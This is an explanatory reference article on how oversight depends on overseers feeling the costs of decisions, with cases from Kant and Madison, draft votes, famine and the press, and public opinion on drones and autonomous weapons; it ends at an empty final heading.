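# Oversight that depends on overseers bearing the costs, and how automation affects it

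## What does it mean for oversight to depend on overseers bearing the costs?

Oversight means watching what an official, a firm or a machine does while holding the power to correct it. After 650 American soldiers died at the Battle of the Wabash in 1791, Congress opened an inquiry into the conduct of their commander, General Arthur St. Clair. It was far from clear at the time that Congress could investigate the executive at all, but *Investigating the investigators* (Cohen, 2026) traces Congress's modern oversight authority to that inquiry.

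Many accounts of why oversight works start from the observation that people correct bad decisions when the harm reaches them or somebody they answer to. An overseer is the person or body with the power to correct those decisions, and an overseer who personally suffers part of the harm is bearing the cost. If oversight depends on overseers feeling the harm, then anything that makes them feel it less without reducing it will weaken the oversight. Automation might do that, since machines and software now do much of the fighting, charging, deciding and checking that people used to do.

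Overseers who are harmed when something goes wrong learn about the problem and have an incentive to stop it. A manager who eats in the staff canteen, for example, finds out that the food is bad and has a reason to change the caterer. If she ate elsewhere, she could learn the same thing from an auditor's report but would have no particular reason to care. A bonus tied to staff satisfaction would give her a reason to act, but she would have to guess what was wrong. Providing missing information may therefore do nothing to create an incentive, and vice versa.

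Harm can also affect an overseer in more than one way. The overseer may be among the victims. For example, researchers have compared the votes of legislators who have draft-age sons with those of their colleagues. More often the harm falls on constituents, who can punish the overseer by voting, suing or complaining. The overseer is then unaffected until the constituents act, and to do that they have to know whom to blame. Or the overseer may need something from the people who are harmed, as an army needs recruits, a tax office needs honest returns and an employer needs staff. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, even claimed that an employer has no more power over an employee than a customer has over a grocer, because either side can stop dealing or go to court. People can withdraw their cooperation without finding out who made a decision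 or persuading anyone that they have a case, but the overseer may not learn why they left.

### A rule for when an overseer steps in

A little arithmetic helps to keep these pieces apart. The rule below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. An overseer lets a policy stand when

**B > sC + qK**

B is what the overseer gains by leaving the policy alone, C is the total harm the policy does, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the overseer. The chance that somebody notices the harm, traces it to the decision and reports it is q, and K is the penalty that then follows, whether lost votes, pay or cooperation.

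Suppose that B is 10, C is 100, s is 0.05, q is 0.3 and K is 20. The overseer's own share of the harm is 5 and the expected penalty is 6. The total of 11 exceeds the gain of 10, so the overseer steps in. If q falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the expected penalty drops to 2 and the total to 7, so the overseer lets the policy stand even though it does the same harm as before.

| Situation (B = 10, C = 100) | s | q | K | sC + qK | Outcome |
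|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | 11 | Overseer steps in |
| Harm seldom traced or reported | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 7 | Policy stands |
| Overseer shielded from the harm | 0 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Policy stands |
| One link broken | 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 5 | Policy stands |
| One link broken, penalty ten times larger | 0.05 | 0 | 200 | 5 | Policy stands |
| One link broken, overseer bears more | 0.12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | Overseer steps in |

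The quantity q is the probability that somebody notices the harm, traces it to a decision, and then tells someone with influence. If the chances of those steps, each given the one before, are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.8, then q is their product, 0.3. If tracing becomes a third as likely, q falls to 0.1. If tracing becomes impossible, q is zero, however alert the victims are and however loudly they complain. A heavier penalty can make up for a low q, so that at a q of 0.1, a K above 50 would get the overseer to resume oversight, but no penalty has any effect when q is zero. The feedback channel is the whole chain from somebody noticing a harm to the cost it imposes on whoever can change the decision.

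A small s creates what economists call moral hazard, which means taking or allowing more risk because someone else bears the losses. The policy in the example does 100 of harm for a gain of 10. An overseer who bore all of the harm would end the policy without any threat of punishment, but one who bore a twentieth of it would count the harm as only 5, which is less than the gain.

Automation can change s, q or K without changing C. Machines that replace soldiers may shrink a legislator's personal stake in a war without reducing the harm to the people being attacked. An electronic toll may make a price rise harder for drivers to notice. When software decides a claim, there may be no official to penalise. Automation can also have the opposite effect, since a computer system that logs every decision can make harm easier to trace, so each case has to be judged on the evidence.

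The rule oversimplifies. Overseers also act from duty, sympathy or legal obligation, and nobody can measure s or q precisely for a real legislature. The rule also assumes that overseers harmed by a policy recognise the cause, but they can suffer from it without doing so. And because B is the overseer's private gain, the rule is a guess at how an overseer will act, not a recommendation.

### Rulers who live with their own decisions

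The classic argument for making overseers bear more of the costs concerns war. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a republic should be more peaceful than a monarchy because citizens whose consent is necessary for war would be bringing its calamities on themselves. They would do the fighting, pay for the war from their own resources, repair the devastation and carry a debt that would embitter the peace. A ruler who owns the state, and is not a member of it, gives up none of his dinners, hunts or country houses, so he can decide on war "as on a pleasure party".

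Kant was comparing two overseers who face the same C, one with a substantial s and one with an s of roughly zero. He based the comparison on what would be "natural" for people in each position and offered no record of which states had fought more. By a republic he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature, and he regarded direct democracy as a form of despotism. The decision to go to war is therefore made by representatives, not by the citizens who would fight and pay. A representative may be too old to serve and rich enough not to mind the tax. The citizens' suffering restrains such a representative only if they can punish him, so Kant's argument depends on their having that power as well as on their bearing the cost.

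Kant also saw that borrowing could weaken this restraint, and one of his preliminary articles would forbid states to borrow for their quarrels with other states. He thought credit gave a government a war chest larger than the treasure of all other states. The taxes behind it would inevitably fail, but perhaps not for a long time, which made war easy for rulers already inclined to it. Borrowing changes when people feel the expense of a war, but doesn't make the war cheaper. Kant's view that credit makes war easy is in some tension with his other argument, which counts debt among the burdens that make citizens cautious. Both effects are possible, and which one occurs depends on how noticeable a future cost is to the people deciding today, which economists call its salience.

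Seven years earlier, James Madison had separated the two restraints more clearly in *The Federalist 57*. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but scholars generally credit Madison.) Critics had charged that the proposed House of Representatives would be drawn from the class with least sympathy for ordinary people, and Madison listed five securities against this. The first three concern character and feeling: voters will tend to choose people of some merit, those people will be grateful, and their vanity will attach them to the system that raised them. Madison thought these "very insufficient" without the fourth, frequent elections, which make members anticipate that voters will review how they used their power. The fifth is that any law members make must apply fully to themselves and their friends, as well as to everybody else. He called this one of the strongest bonds between rulers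 and people.

In the terms of the rule, elections supply K, and living under one's own laws supplies s. Madison asked what would stop the House from exempting its members from the laws it passes. He answered that the nature of just laws would, and above all the vigilant spirit of the American people. If that spirit ever tolerated a law that bound the people but not the legislature, he wrote, the people would tolerate "any thing but liberty". Voters therefore have to defend the overseers' exposure to their own laws, and a legislature that no longer fears its voters can remove s by exempting itself.

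Applying a law equally to legislators and other citizens also doesn't guarantee that it will affect them equally. A cut in unemployment benefit applies to everyone on the same terms, but hardly any legislator will ever be affected by it.

### The monitor who keeps what is left over

Economists found the same problem inside firms. Alchian and Demsetz begin with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. An observer who knows only the total weight loaded in a day cannot tell how much each man contributed. Formally, output Z depends on the men's inputs X₁ and X₂, and ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero. This means that what one man's effort adds depends on the other's effort, so the total cannot be split into separate contributions. The result is moral hazard, because a man who slackens enjoys all of the extra rest but bears only part of the lost output, while his colleagues bear the remainder.

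One remedy is to appoint a monitor who watches how the others work. Alchian and Demsetz ask who will monitor the monitor, and propose paying everyone else an agreed amount and letting the monitor keep whatever is left. Slack supervision then reduces the monitor's own income. The monitor, whom economists call the residual claimant, also needs the power to observe the work, hire and dismiss members, and renegotiate with each one separately. They define the owner of the classical firm as the person who holds all these rights, including the right to the residual, along with the right to sell them. Felt harm gives an overseer both incentive and information. Here the residual provides the incentive and the right to observe provides a means of getting the information, and either would be much less useful without the other.

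The arrangement weakens as more people share the remainder. Under equal sharing, a shirker in a team of two bears half of the loss he causes, and in a team of twenty he bears 5 per cent, which is the value of s in the worked example. Alchian and Demsetz therefore expected profit-sharing to survive mainly in small partnerships, such as those of lawyers, where watching someone work reveals little about what he is thinking. They also discussed Yugoslavia, where employees shared in the profits of even large firms, so a manager's own stake was small. Committees of workers there could recommend that the state end a manager's contract. Alchian and Demsetz conjectured that the committees had this right because the sharing gave managers too much reason to shirk. If so, Yugoslav firms used a higher K to compensate for a low s.

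Petty abuses illustrate the tracing step, in which overseers establish who was responsible for a harm. Administrators knew that university staff used office telephones and postage for private purposes, but the practice continued because tracing each case would have cost more than it saved. Discovering a harm takes less effort than finding out whose decision caused it, and much oversight stops once the harm is known.

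This is all theory, and several of its steps are offered as conjectures. It also covers only harm that shows up in the owner's accounts. An owner who keeps the remainder has a strong reason to notice idle dockers, but much less reason to notice smoke drifting over the neighbours, unless they can make the owner pay for the damage.

### Letting the victims raise the alarm

A legislature oversees thousands of decisions that will never affect its members. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that scholars in the 1960s and 1970s, who often concluded that Congress had neglected oversight, were looking for the wrong activity. They distinguished police-patrol oversight, in which the overseer looks for problems through inspections, audits or sampling, from fire-alarm oversight, in which the overseer waits for the people or groups who are harmed to complain.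 In the account of this argument given by Cameron and Gordon (2021) in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when an agency departs from what Congress wanted. Others do the monitoring, so it uses little or none of Congress's own resources. An agency that expects complaints may behave well enough that nobody needs to make one, so Congress may be in control even when it looks idle.

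Fire-alarm oversight is the most serious challenge to the idea that overseers must bear the costs themselves, because it can work with an s of zero, provided that the victims feel the harm, know where to report it and find somebody with a reason to listen. Members of Congress have such reasons, since committees and their chairs use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016). The choice between alarms and patrols may also be less stark than the labels suggest, since Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found signs that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed.

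But q now depends entirely on the victims' feelings, which are a biased measure. Cameron and Gordon draw on a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. Similarly, students complain to a professor about unexpectedly low marks but not unexpectedly high ones. An overseer who relies on complaints will therefore hear about errors that hurt the people affected and miss errors that favor them. Some complainants also raise false alarms. In a model of the American courts, a dissenting judge with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the Supreme Court learns to ignore it. Other alarms are impossible to check. Cameron and Gordon conclude that an election challenger's warnings are valuable only if voters can verify them with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent calls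 them fake and voters disregard them.

Theorists can partly specify when handing decisions to officials amounts to giving up control. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, used models to derive the conditions under which legislators can cope with officials who know more than they do. Delegation improves government under some conditions and amounts to abdication under others. Earlier writers on both sides of this question had tended to assume the answer.

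The penalty K can be small even if q is perfect, because a voter who thinks the challenger is worse than the incumbent has no forward-looking reason to punish the incumbent, whatever the incumbent did. Raising K improves decisions only when voters can tell what those decisions did, and otherwise it can backfire. Stephenson and Gersen's *Over-Accountability* describes cases in which fully rational but poorly informed citizens reward bad actions and punish good ones, so stronger accountability makes officials serve them worse. When voters can see a politician's actions but the results arrive late, the politician may do something popular while knowing that it will fail.

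### Where the chain breaks

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, calls arrangements that cut the channel altogether "accountability sinks". In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he defined an accountability sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner, so that nobody can answer for it. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) argues that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it, in a passage quoted in Working Library's reading note *Accountability sinks*. For practical purposes, then, a sink is an arrangement in which nobody the harmed person can reach is able to change the decision.

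The same note gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the balance sheet. Months later, a guest arrives to find that the room is not ready. The desk clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and has no way to reach the executive. So q is still zero for the executive, even though the guest has noticed the harm and complained about it.

Some accountability sinks are worth having, because no modern economy could run if an individual had to make every decision and answer for it personally. A judge who applies a written law instead of a private opinion is passing the decision to a rule, and most people want judges to do that. Managers also face far more information than they can handle. Davies borrows a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and information, that a control system must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. No manager can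 meet that standard alone, so managers set budgets and objectives and leave each department to itself as long as nothing appears to be wrong. This is fire-alarm oversight inside a firm, and it works only if news of problems reaches the managers.

He therefore thinks that rebuilding the link through which people at the bottom of a system can reach decision-makers matters more than rebuilding accountability as such. Without that link, decision-makers' understanding becomes less accurate, and the people below find being ignored intolerable. The hotel lacks such a link, while the judge's rule has one if the losing party can appeal and a legislature can amend the law.

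Accountability sinks don't require computers. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* describes a couple who end their quarrels over the washing-up by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it is not their turn. A Working Library observes that delegating a decision to an algorithm is a convenient way to build a sink, but that companies and governments were already good at building them, and that AI escalates and expands this existing practice.

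## Do officials act differently when the harm reaches them?

Overseers exposed to a harm are hard to compare with those who aren't, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. A legislator who was once unemployed may vote differently on unemployment benefits from one who never was, but they probably also differ in party, district and upbringing. Votes on conscription allow a cleaner comparison. When Congress voted on the draft, some members had sons who could be called up and others had daughters of the same age who couldn't, and the sex of a member's child was a matter of chance.

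### Legislators with sons of draft age

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, used this accident to test the idea, which they trace to Kant, that leaders go to war because other people bear the costs. They collected 248 roll-call votes on conscription in the House and Senate from 1917 to 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The pro-draft side of a vote wasn't always obvious. One 1917 amendment would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days. Newspapers of the time reported that isolationists supported it because the original bill did not call for volunteers at all. Using such reports, the researchers could classify 140 of the votes. They then used census records, obituaries and other biographical sources to trace the families of the 2,287 legislators involved, and found 5,737 children.

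Legislators with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than comparable legislators with a draft-age daughter. Average support was 58 per cent. The comparison holds the number of sons and the number of children constant, so the gap does not come from a general effect of raising boys. It is roughly as large as the gap associated with party loyalty, as McGuirk and colleagues estimate that legislators were about 11 points more likely to support conscription when the president belonged to their own party.

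The gap may understate the effect, because a daughter's husband could be drafted too. Among legislators with only daughters, those with a daughter of draft age supported conscription in 61 per cent of votes, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

The researchers also used the draft's upper age limit, which varied between 25 and 45 depending on the bill. They compared legislators whose only son was just too old to be drafted with those whose only son was just young enough, and ran the same comparison for only daughters as a check.

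| Comparison | Difference in support for conscription |
|---|---|
| Draft-age son, against draft-age daughter | 7 to 11 points lower |
| Same comparison, following individual legislators over time | 6 to 11 points lower |
| Only son just over the age limit, against just under | 18.8 points higher |
| Only daughter just over the age limit, against just under | About zero |

The age limit helps to explain why the sons mattered. A father whose son may be called up has good reason to find out what conscription does to people. He may also come to sympathize with every family in the same position, which McGuirk and colleagues discussed as "empathy" in an earlier version of the paper. If either this knowledge or this sympathy explained his votes, his opposition to the draft would persist after his son passed the age limit, or at least fade slowly, because other people's sons would still be in as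 much danger as before.

The effect didn't persist. A year after their youngest son passed the age limit, legislators were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support conscription than they had been a year before it, relative to legislators whose youngest daughter passed the same age. The estimates for single years are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with the jump in support at the age limit. Legislators' incentive to oppose conscription ended when their sons were no longer at risk, and whatever they had learned in the meantime wasn't enough to keep their votes from changing. Their concern evidently didn't extend far beyond their own families.

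To check their classification of the votes, the researchers identified well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and looked at which side other members took. On draft measures, legislators with draft-age sons were again about 7 to 11 points less likely to vote with the hawks. On measures unrelated to the draft, they were no less likely to do so than other members. Those measures covered all kinds of business, so this doesn't directly test how closely these legislators supervised a war, but nothing in the results suggests that having a son at risk made them more careful about anything except the draft.

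It is also unclear whether the parents' votes were better. McGuirk and colleagues say it is uncertain which group represented its constituents more faithfully. Legislators may ignore the costs of conscription if they have no son at risk, or its benefits if they do. During the First World War, when the draft seems to have been popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to be re-elected. By the Cold War, when it was unpopular, that disadvantage had disappeared.

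Conscription's supporters won 88 of the 103 votes in the main analysis, and the researchers estimate that they would have lost 30 of those if every member had had a draft-age son. Those 30 include votes on a 1970 proposal to replace the draft with better-paid volunteers and a 1971 proposal to withdraw from southeast Asia. The estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed, including which measures came to a vote.

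Madison hoped that legislators would show restraint if their laws also bound them. In 1917, Representative Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment that would have applied this principle to the draft by making members of Congress liable for conscription. The House rejected it by 130 votes to 86.

### A foul river and delayed flights

In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so strongly of London's sewage that members of Parliament could barely use their committee rooms. One of them, Owen Stanley, told the Commons that he was "glad the evil had come home to themselves", because the public would probably get relief sooner. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, two engineers appointed in 1854 to study the problem had proposed sewers that would intercept the waste and carry it downriver. But the Metropolitan Board of Works, which was responsible for London's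 drainage, could not proceed without approval from a government commissioner, who had rejected two of its plans.

Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill on 15 July that removed the need for this approval. According to Hansard, he also proposed a special forty-year tax on Londoners and a government guarantee for £3 million of borrowing. The bill became law in 18 days.

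Parliament had another reason to hurry besides the smell. According to Habitats & Heritage's *The Great Stink*, the session ended on 2 August, the day the bill became law, and Parliament would not sit again until February. Hansard reports that an MP named Butler complained in a debate that the House was legislating too hastily and unfairly. He said that towns upstream also emptied their sewage into the river, but only Londoners would pay to clean it.

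Members of Parliament were also partly mistaken about the harm. London Museum's *A very smelly summer in the city* explains that people of the time blamed disease on the smell and didn't think water spread it. Moving the sewage away from central London happened to reduce both the smell and the contamination of drinking water. If Parliament had found a cheap way to remove the smell and leave the sewage in the river, its members would have felt much better, but Londoners would have gone on drinking contaminated water.

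Congress moved even faster in April 2013. Automatic budget cuts known as the sequester had forced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed hundreds of flights a day. The leave began on 21 April, and by 26 April both chambers had passed a bill that let the agency end it by moving up to $253 million within its budget. The Senate's version had a handwritten final paragraph, according to ABC News' *Congress Passes Bill to End Sequester Flight Delays* (2013). Members were about to leave for a week's recess, and Government Executive's *Senate Passes Bill to End FAA Furloughs* (2013) noted that the Senate had acted just in time for them to fly home.

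The senators may have been protecting their own travel plans, but they were also about to meet their voters. Espo (2013), in *Congress approves bill to end airport delays*, observed that the recess would have been less pleasant if angry travellers had confronted them. Personal inconvenience and fear of voters were both reasons to end the delays, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The bill dealt only with the part of the sequester that was delaying flights. The sequester cut $85 billion across the government, and Democrats argued for lifting all of it, as ABC13's *Congress approves bill to end airport delays in wake of FAA furloughs* reported.

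Flight disruption probably also helped end the government shutdown of autumn 2025, though it was one of several causes. On 9 November, the fortieth day, eight senators who usually voted with the Democrats joined Republicans to advance a deal. Airlines cancelled more than 2,900 flights that day, the most of any day in the shutdown. Fortune (2025) attributed the cancellations to an FAA order to reduce traffic, a shortage of controllers and bad weather.

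In explaining their votes, the senators gave flights a smaller role than the timing suggests. According to Groves's *8 Democrats voted with Republicans on a shutdown deal* (2025), only the two senators from Nevada, whose economy depends on tourism, emphasised air travel. Catherine Cortez Masto had already been voting to reopen the government. Jacky Rosen changed her vote, but she cited the loss of food aid as well as the damage to travel. Others who switched pointed to food aid, mass layoffs of federal workers or the lack of any better deal. Axios' *Democrats fold on biggest government shutdown demand* (2025) attributed the shift to fatigue and frustration. None of the eight was up for re-election in 2026, as Fortune noted, so they were not acting to save their seats that year. However, politicians choose which reasons to give in public, so their statements may leave out some that mattered.

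A year later, a much larger disruption produced a slower response. In November 2026 a four-hour nationwide halt to departures cancelled or delayed more than 20,000 flights. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, then raised his request for modernising air traffic control from $30 billion to $50.1 billion. Rosenberg (2026), in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*, reports that sceptical members of both parties asked what had happened to the $12.5 billion Congress had already provided, and that Senator Tammy Duckworth objected that a page-and-a-half letter was not a plan. Allowing an agency to move $253 million it already had was an easier decision. Congress may also have overseen the agency better by asking questions in 2026 than by rushing in 2013.

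People tell the stories of 1858 and 2013 because lawmakers suffered and then acted quickly. Nobody keeps a list of the nuisances lawmakers put up with for years, or of the bills they rushed through without suffering, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often suffering leads lawmakers to act. The cases also lack a comparison group, whereas the draft study compared legislators who voted on the same measure but differed in whether their own child was at risk.

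### Rulers who never go hungry

Famine rarely reaches the people in charge. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that famines kill millions of people but never the rulers, and that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Ministers in democracies are as safe from hunger as dictators are, but on Sen's account they face political consequences for a famine because of elections, opposition parties and a free press.

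Sen argues that the press makes a famine embarrassing for the government and also informs the government that the famine is happening. During the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which Sen estimates killed close to 30 million people, local officials competed to report good harvests, and the leadership in Beijing believed it had far more grain than it did. No newspaper could correct the figures. Even leaders who cared deeply about the victims would have been badly misinformed.

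Elections alone might not be enough either. Sen notes that a famine seldom affects more than 5 or 10 per cent of a population, too few to vote a government out. The famine threatens the government only when other voters hear about it and care. India has avoided major famines since independence, but its elections and newspapers have done much less to reduce everyday undernourishment, which kills more slowly and seldom makes the news. Some scholars also dispute the historical claim, citing food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether those count as famines depends partly on the definition.

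Comparing India with China can't isolate the effect of the press, because the two countries differed in many other ways. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess made a closer comparison in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). They studied how the governments of 16 Indian states, all under the same national constitution, responded when harvests fell or floods damaged crops between 1958 and 1992. The states could distribute food through public shops or spend money on disaster relief.

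State governments did more where more people read newspapers and where elections were more competitive. A 1 per cent increase in newspaper circulation was associated with about 2.4 per cent more public food distribution and 5.5 per cent more relief spending. Papers in regional languages accounted for the result, rather than those in English or Hindi, which makes sense if responsiveness depends on local voters being able to find out what their state government is doing. Richer states were not noticeably more responsive than poorer ones.

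These results support Sen's mechanism but aren't conclusive. Newspapers didn't spread across India at random, and a population that reads more may also be better at pressuring officials in other ways. Besley and Burgess also measured food and money, not how many people survived. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that overseers can respond to a harm they will never suffer, provided somebody reports it and voters can punish them for it.

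### Rewarding the rescue

Voters who punish officials for the harm they feel can also push those officials towards the wrong policy. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared how voters responded to federal relief spending, which helps people after a flood or hurricane, and to preparedness spending, which is made beforehand to reduce the damage.

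Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but gave it no detectable reward for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to neglect preparedness and spend generously on repairs after a disaster.

When prevention succeeds, people have no harm to notice. A family whose house floods knows what it lost and who sent the cheque, but a family whose house stays dry because of a levee may never learn that it was in danger, so it has no reason to thank anyone. Neglecting prevention does eventually cause harm that people notice, but by then the harm may be very hard to trace to a budget from ten years earlier, and the officials who wrote that budget may have left office.

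The 15-dollar figure is an average over many projects, so the next dollar might not do as well. The government also spent far less on preparedness than on relief, which makes any reward from voters for preparedness harder to detect. Voters may be reasonable to reward relief, since they can learn something about the people in charge from a competent rescue. But they can see a competent rescue much more easily than a competent precaution, so an official who depends on their gratitude will tend to provide more rescues.

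## Is force easier to use when machines take the soldiers' risks?

Drones and autonomous weapons let a country attack without putting its own soldiers in danger. A combat drone is an armed aircraft whose pilot sits somewhere else, often thousands of miles away. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war because they would suffer it, and legislators with draft-age sons were more cautious about conscription. If machines do the fighting, citizens and legislators may have nobody to lose.

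### Why safer soldiers might mean more war

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing any Americans. Drones can also circle a target for hours, which gives their operators time to identify it and wait for bystanders to leave. With earlier weapons, commanders had to choose between these advantages, because an aircraft that flew low enough to aim well was also easier to hit.

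Suppose that voters act as a single overseer, and that a campaign of strikes would do 100 units of harm, 10 to their own soldiers and 90 to people in the country under attack. In the rule B > sC + qK, the voters' share of the harm, s, is 0.1. If nobody will punish them for their choice, they will accept the campaign only if it gains them more than 10 units. If drones remove the risk to the soldiers, total harm falls by a tenth, which is a real benefit, but the voters' share falls to zero. They will then accept a campaign that gains them 1 unit and does 90 units of harm to other people.

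Lowering the cost of war to one state also leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 40 and 60. If drones cut the first state's cost to 2, it expects 48 from fighting, and the range shrinks to between 48 and 60. A deal is still possible, but the negotiators have less room for error. Nuclear weapons may have widened the range, since they make war between the states that own them enormously destructive.

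These arguments don't explain why voters, who are supposed to restrain their leaders, would go along with more war. Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist, offered an explanation in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). A conscript army takes recruits from poor families as well as rich ones. An army that relies on expensive equipment draws mostly on taxes, and rich families pay more of those. In most democracies the median voter, whose income is in the middle of the distribution, earns less than the average. Suppose that the median income is 40,000, the average is 60,000 and everyone pays tax at the same rate. A war that costs 300 per person then costs the median voter only 200. Since the median voter gets as much protection from the war as anyone else, they have good reason to support more use of force.

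Caverley used this theory to explain why the United States relied so heavily on bombing and artillery against guerrillas in Vietnam, although critics at the time thought that putting more soldiers among the villagers would have worked better. He argued that voters preferred a less effective war that used more money to a more effective one that took more lives. In his account, voters understand the costs, undeceived by their leaders, and know that other people will bear most of them, which is moral hazard on the scale of an electorate. A leader who fears these voters will use force more readily, so elections don't solve the problem.

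Weaker restraint doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Fear of casualties can keep a government out of a reckless war, but it can also stop it from defending an ally or preventing a massacre. Critics of drones expect that reducing this fear will mostly lead to reckless wars, but until the 2010s they had little evidence besides anecdotes and a few opinion polls.

### Drones, troops and the weather

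Walsh and Schulzke tested the claim on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. They asked each person to imagine being the Secretary of Defense and to choose between two proposed attacks, and repeated this with five different pairs, which produced 10,000 descriptions of attacks. A computer filled in six details of each attack at random:

- the weapon, which could be a drone, an aircraft with a crew of two, or ground troops in armoured vehicles
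- the target, either a commander or low-level fighters
- the likelihood of success
- the likelihood of civilian casualties
- the objective
- a foreign ally or organisation that supported or opposed the attack

Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each of them mattered on its own.

Walsh and Schulzke's respondents were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than an attack by drones. This was true of both parties, although Republicans rated attacks of all kinds more highly, at 4.7 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 among Democrats. But respondents supported drones and crewed aircraft about equally, with no statistically significant difference. When asked afterwards, they rated the risk to American personnel markedly higher for crewed aircraft than for drones, but the extra danger didn't affect their choices much. If the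 risk to soldiers restrains the public, governments have had a way around most of that restraint for the century they have been attacking from the air, since it seems to disappear even when the aircraft have crews.

The preference for drones over troops was also modest. It was about as large as the difference in support between an attack on terrorist bases and one to protect oil shipments, and smaller than the effect of likely civilian casualties or of a good chance of success. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that the choice of weapon would determine whether a majority supported an attack only when opinion was closely divided. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which put large numbers of ground troops in danger.

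Someone who must choose between two attacks and picks the one that endangers fewer soldiers hasn't necessarily become more willing to use force. To show that drones weaken restraint, researchers need to find people approving attacks they would otherwise have refused. In Walsh and Schulzke's other experiments, which used different designs, drones also made people somewhat more willing to support military action, but the effect was again fairly small.

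Walsh later came to suspect that even this was an overestimate. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, observed that leaders don't choose weapons at random. They may, for example, use drones where ground troops would be in particular danger. People may therefore infer something about the conflict from the word "drones". Someone who reads that troops will attack may picture a different enemy or a longer commitment than someone who reads that drones will. If their answers differ, they may be judging different wars, and the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference comes from the risk to soldiers.

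In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh told people that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Because the weather is unrelated to the enemy's strength or the mission's importance, respondents had no reason to infer anything about either from the weapon. With this change, people supported drone attacks and troop attacks equally. The weather served the same purpose here as the sex of a legislator's child did in the study of draft votes.

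The preference for drones disappeared in the new experiments, even though drones still spared the soldiers. This suggests that much of the original preference came from assumptions about the mission rather than from a wish to protect soldiers. But the experiments may have missed a real difference, and a story about the weather may have distracted people from thinking about casualties.

Another reason for caution is that all of these experiments asked people about imaginary attacks in which nobody had yet died. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, public support fell as American deaths accumulated over months and years. Drones might therefore do little to increase support for starting a war but much to keep support from falling later, and a short survey about a single attack would miss that effect.

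### Weapons that choose their own targets

A drone's pilot is already out of danger, so making the weapon autonomous does little more to protect soldiers. Autonomy may have more effect on who gets the blame. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much of the decision the machine made. People trusted the weapon's reliability about as much when it was fully autonomous as when a human controlled it. But when a mistake killed civilians, the more autonomous the machine was, the less they blamed the human operator.

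That seems fair to the operator, who may not have chosen the target. But public anger can restrain whoever approved the weapon and whoever ordered its use only if it reaches them. If the blame moves from the operator to a general or a minister, autonomy might even improve oversight, because generals and ministers have more power to prevent the next mistake. If nobody is blamed, the weapon is an accountability sink. The finding about operators is compatible with either outcome.

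People may also object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, whether or not their own side is at risk. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI would be, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the defence system least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

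Moral objections also had little influence on people's views of military AI as a whole. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17), but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support far more strongly (0.74). The question described a defensive system, so people might object more to an autonomous weapon that attacks. Jungherr and colleagues also asked which uses were appropriate, not whether having them would make respondents more willing to go to war. Still, a public that gives a middling score to a machine authorised to kill on its own is unlikely to restrain its government much on moral grounds.

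### Putting the costs back

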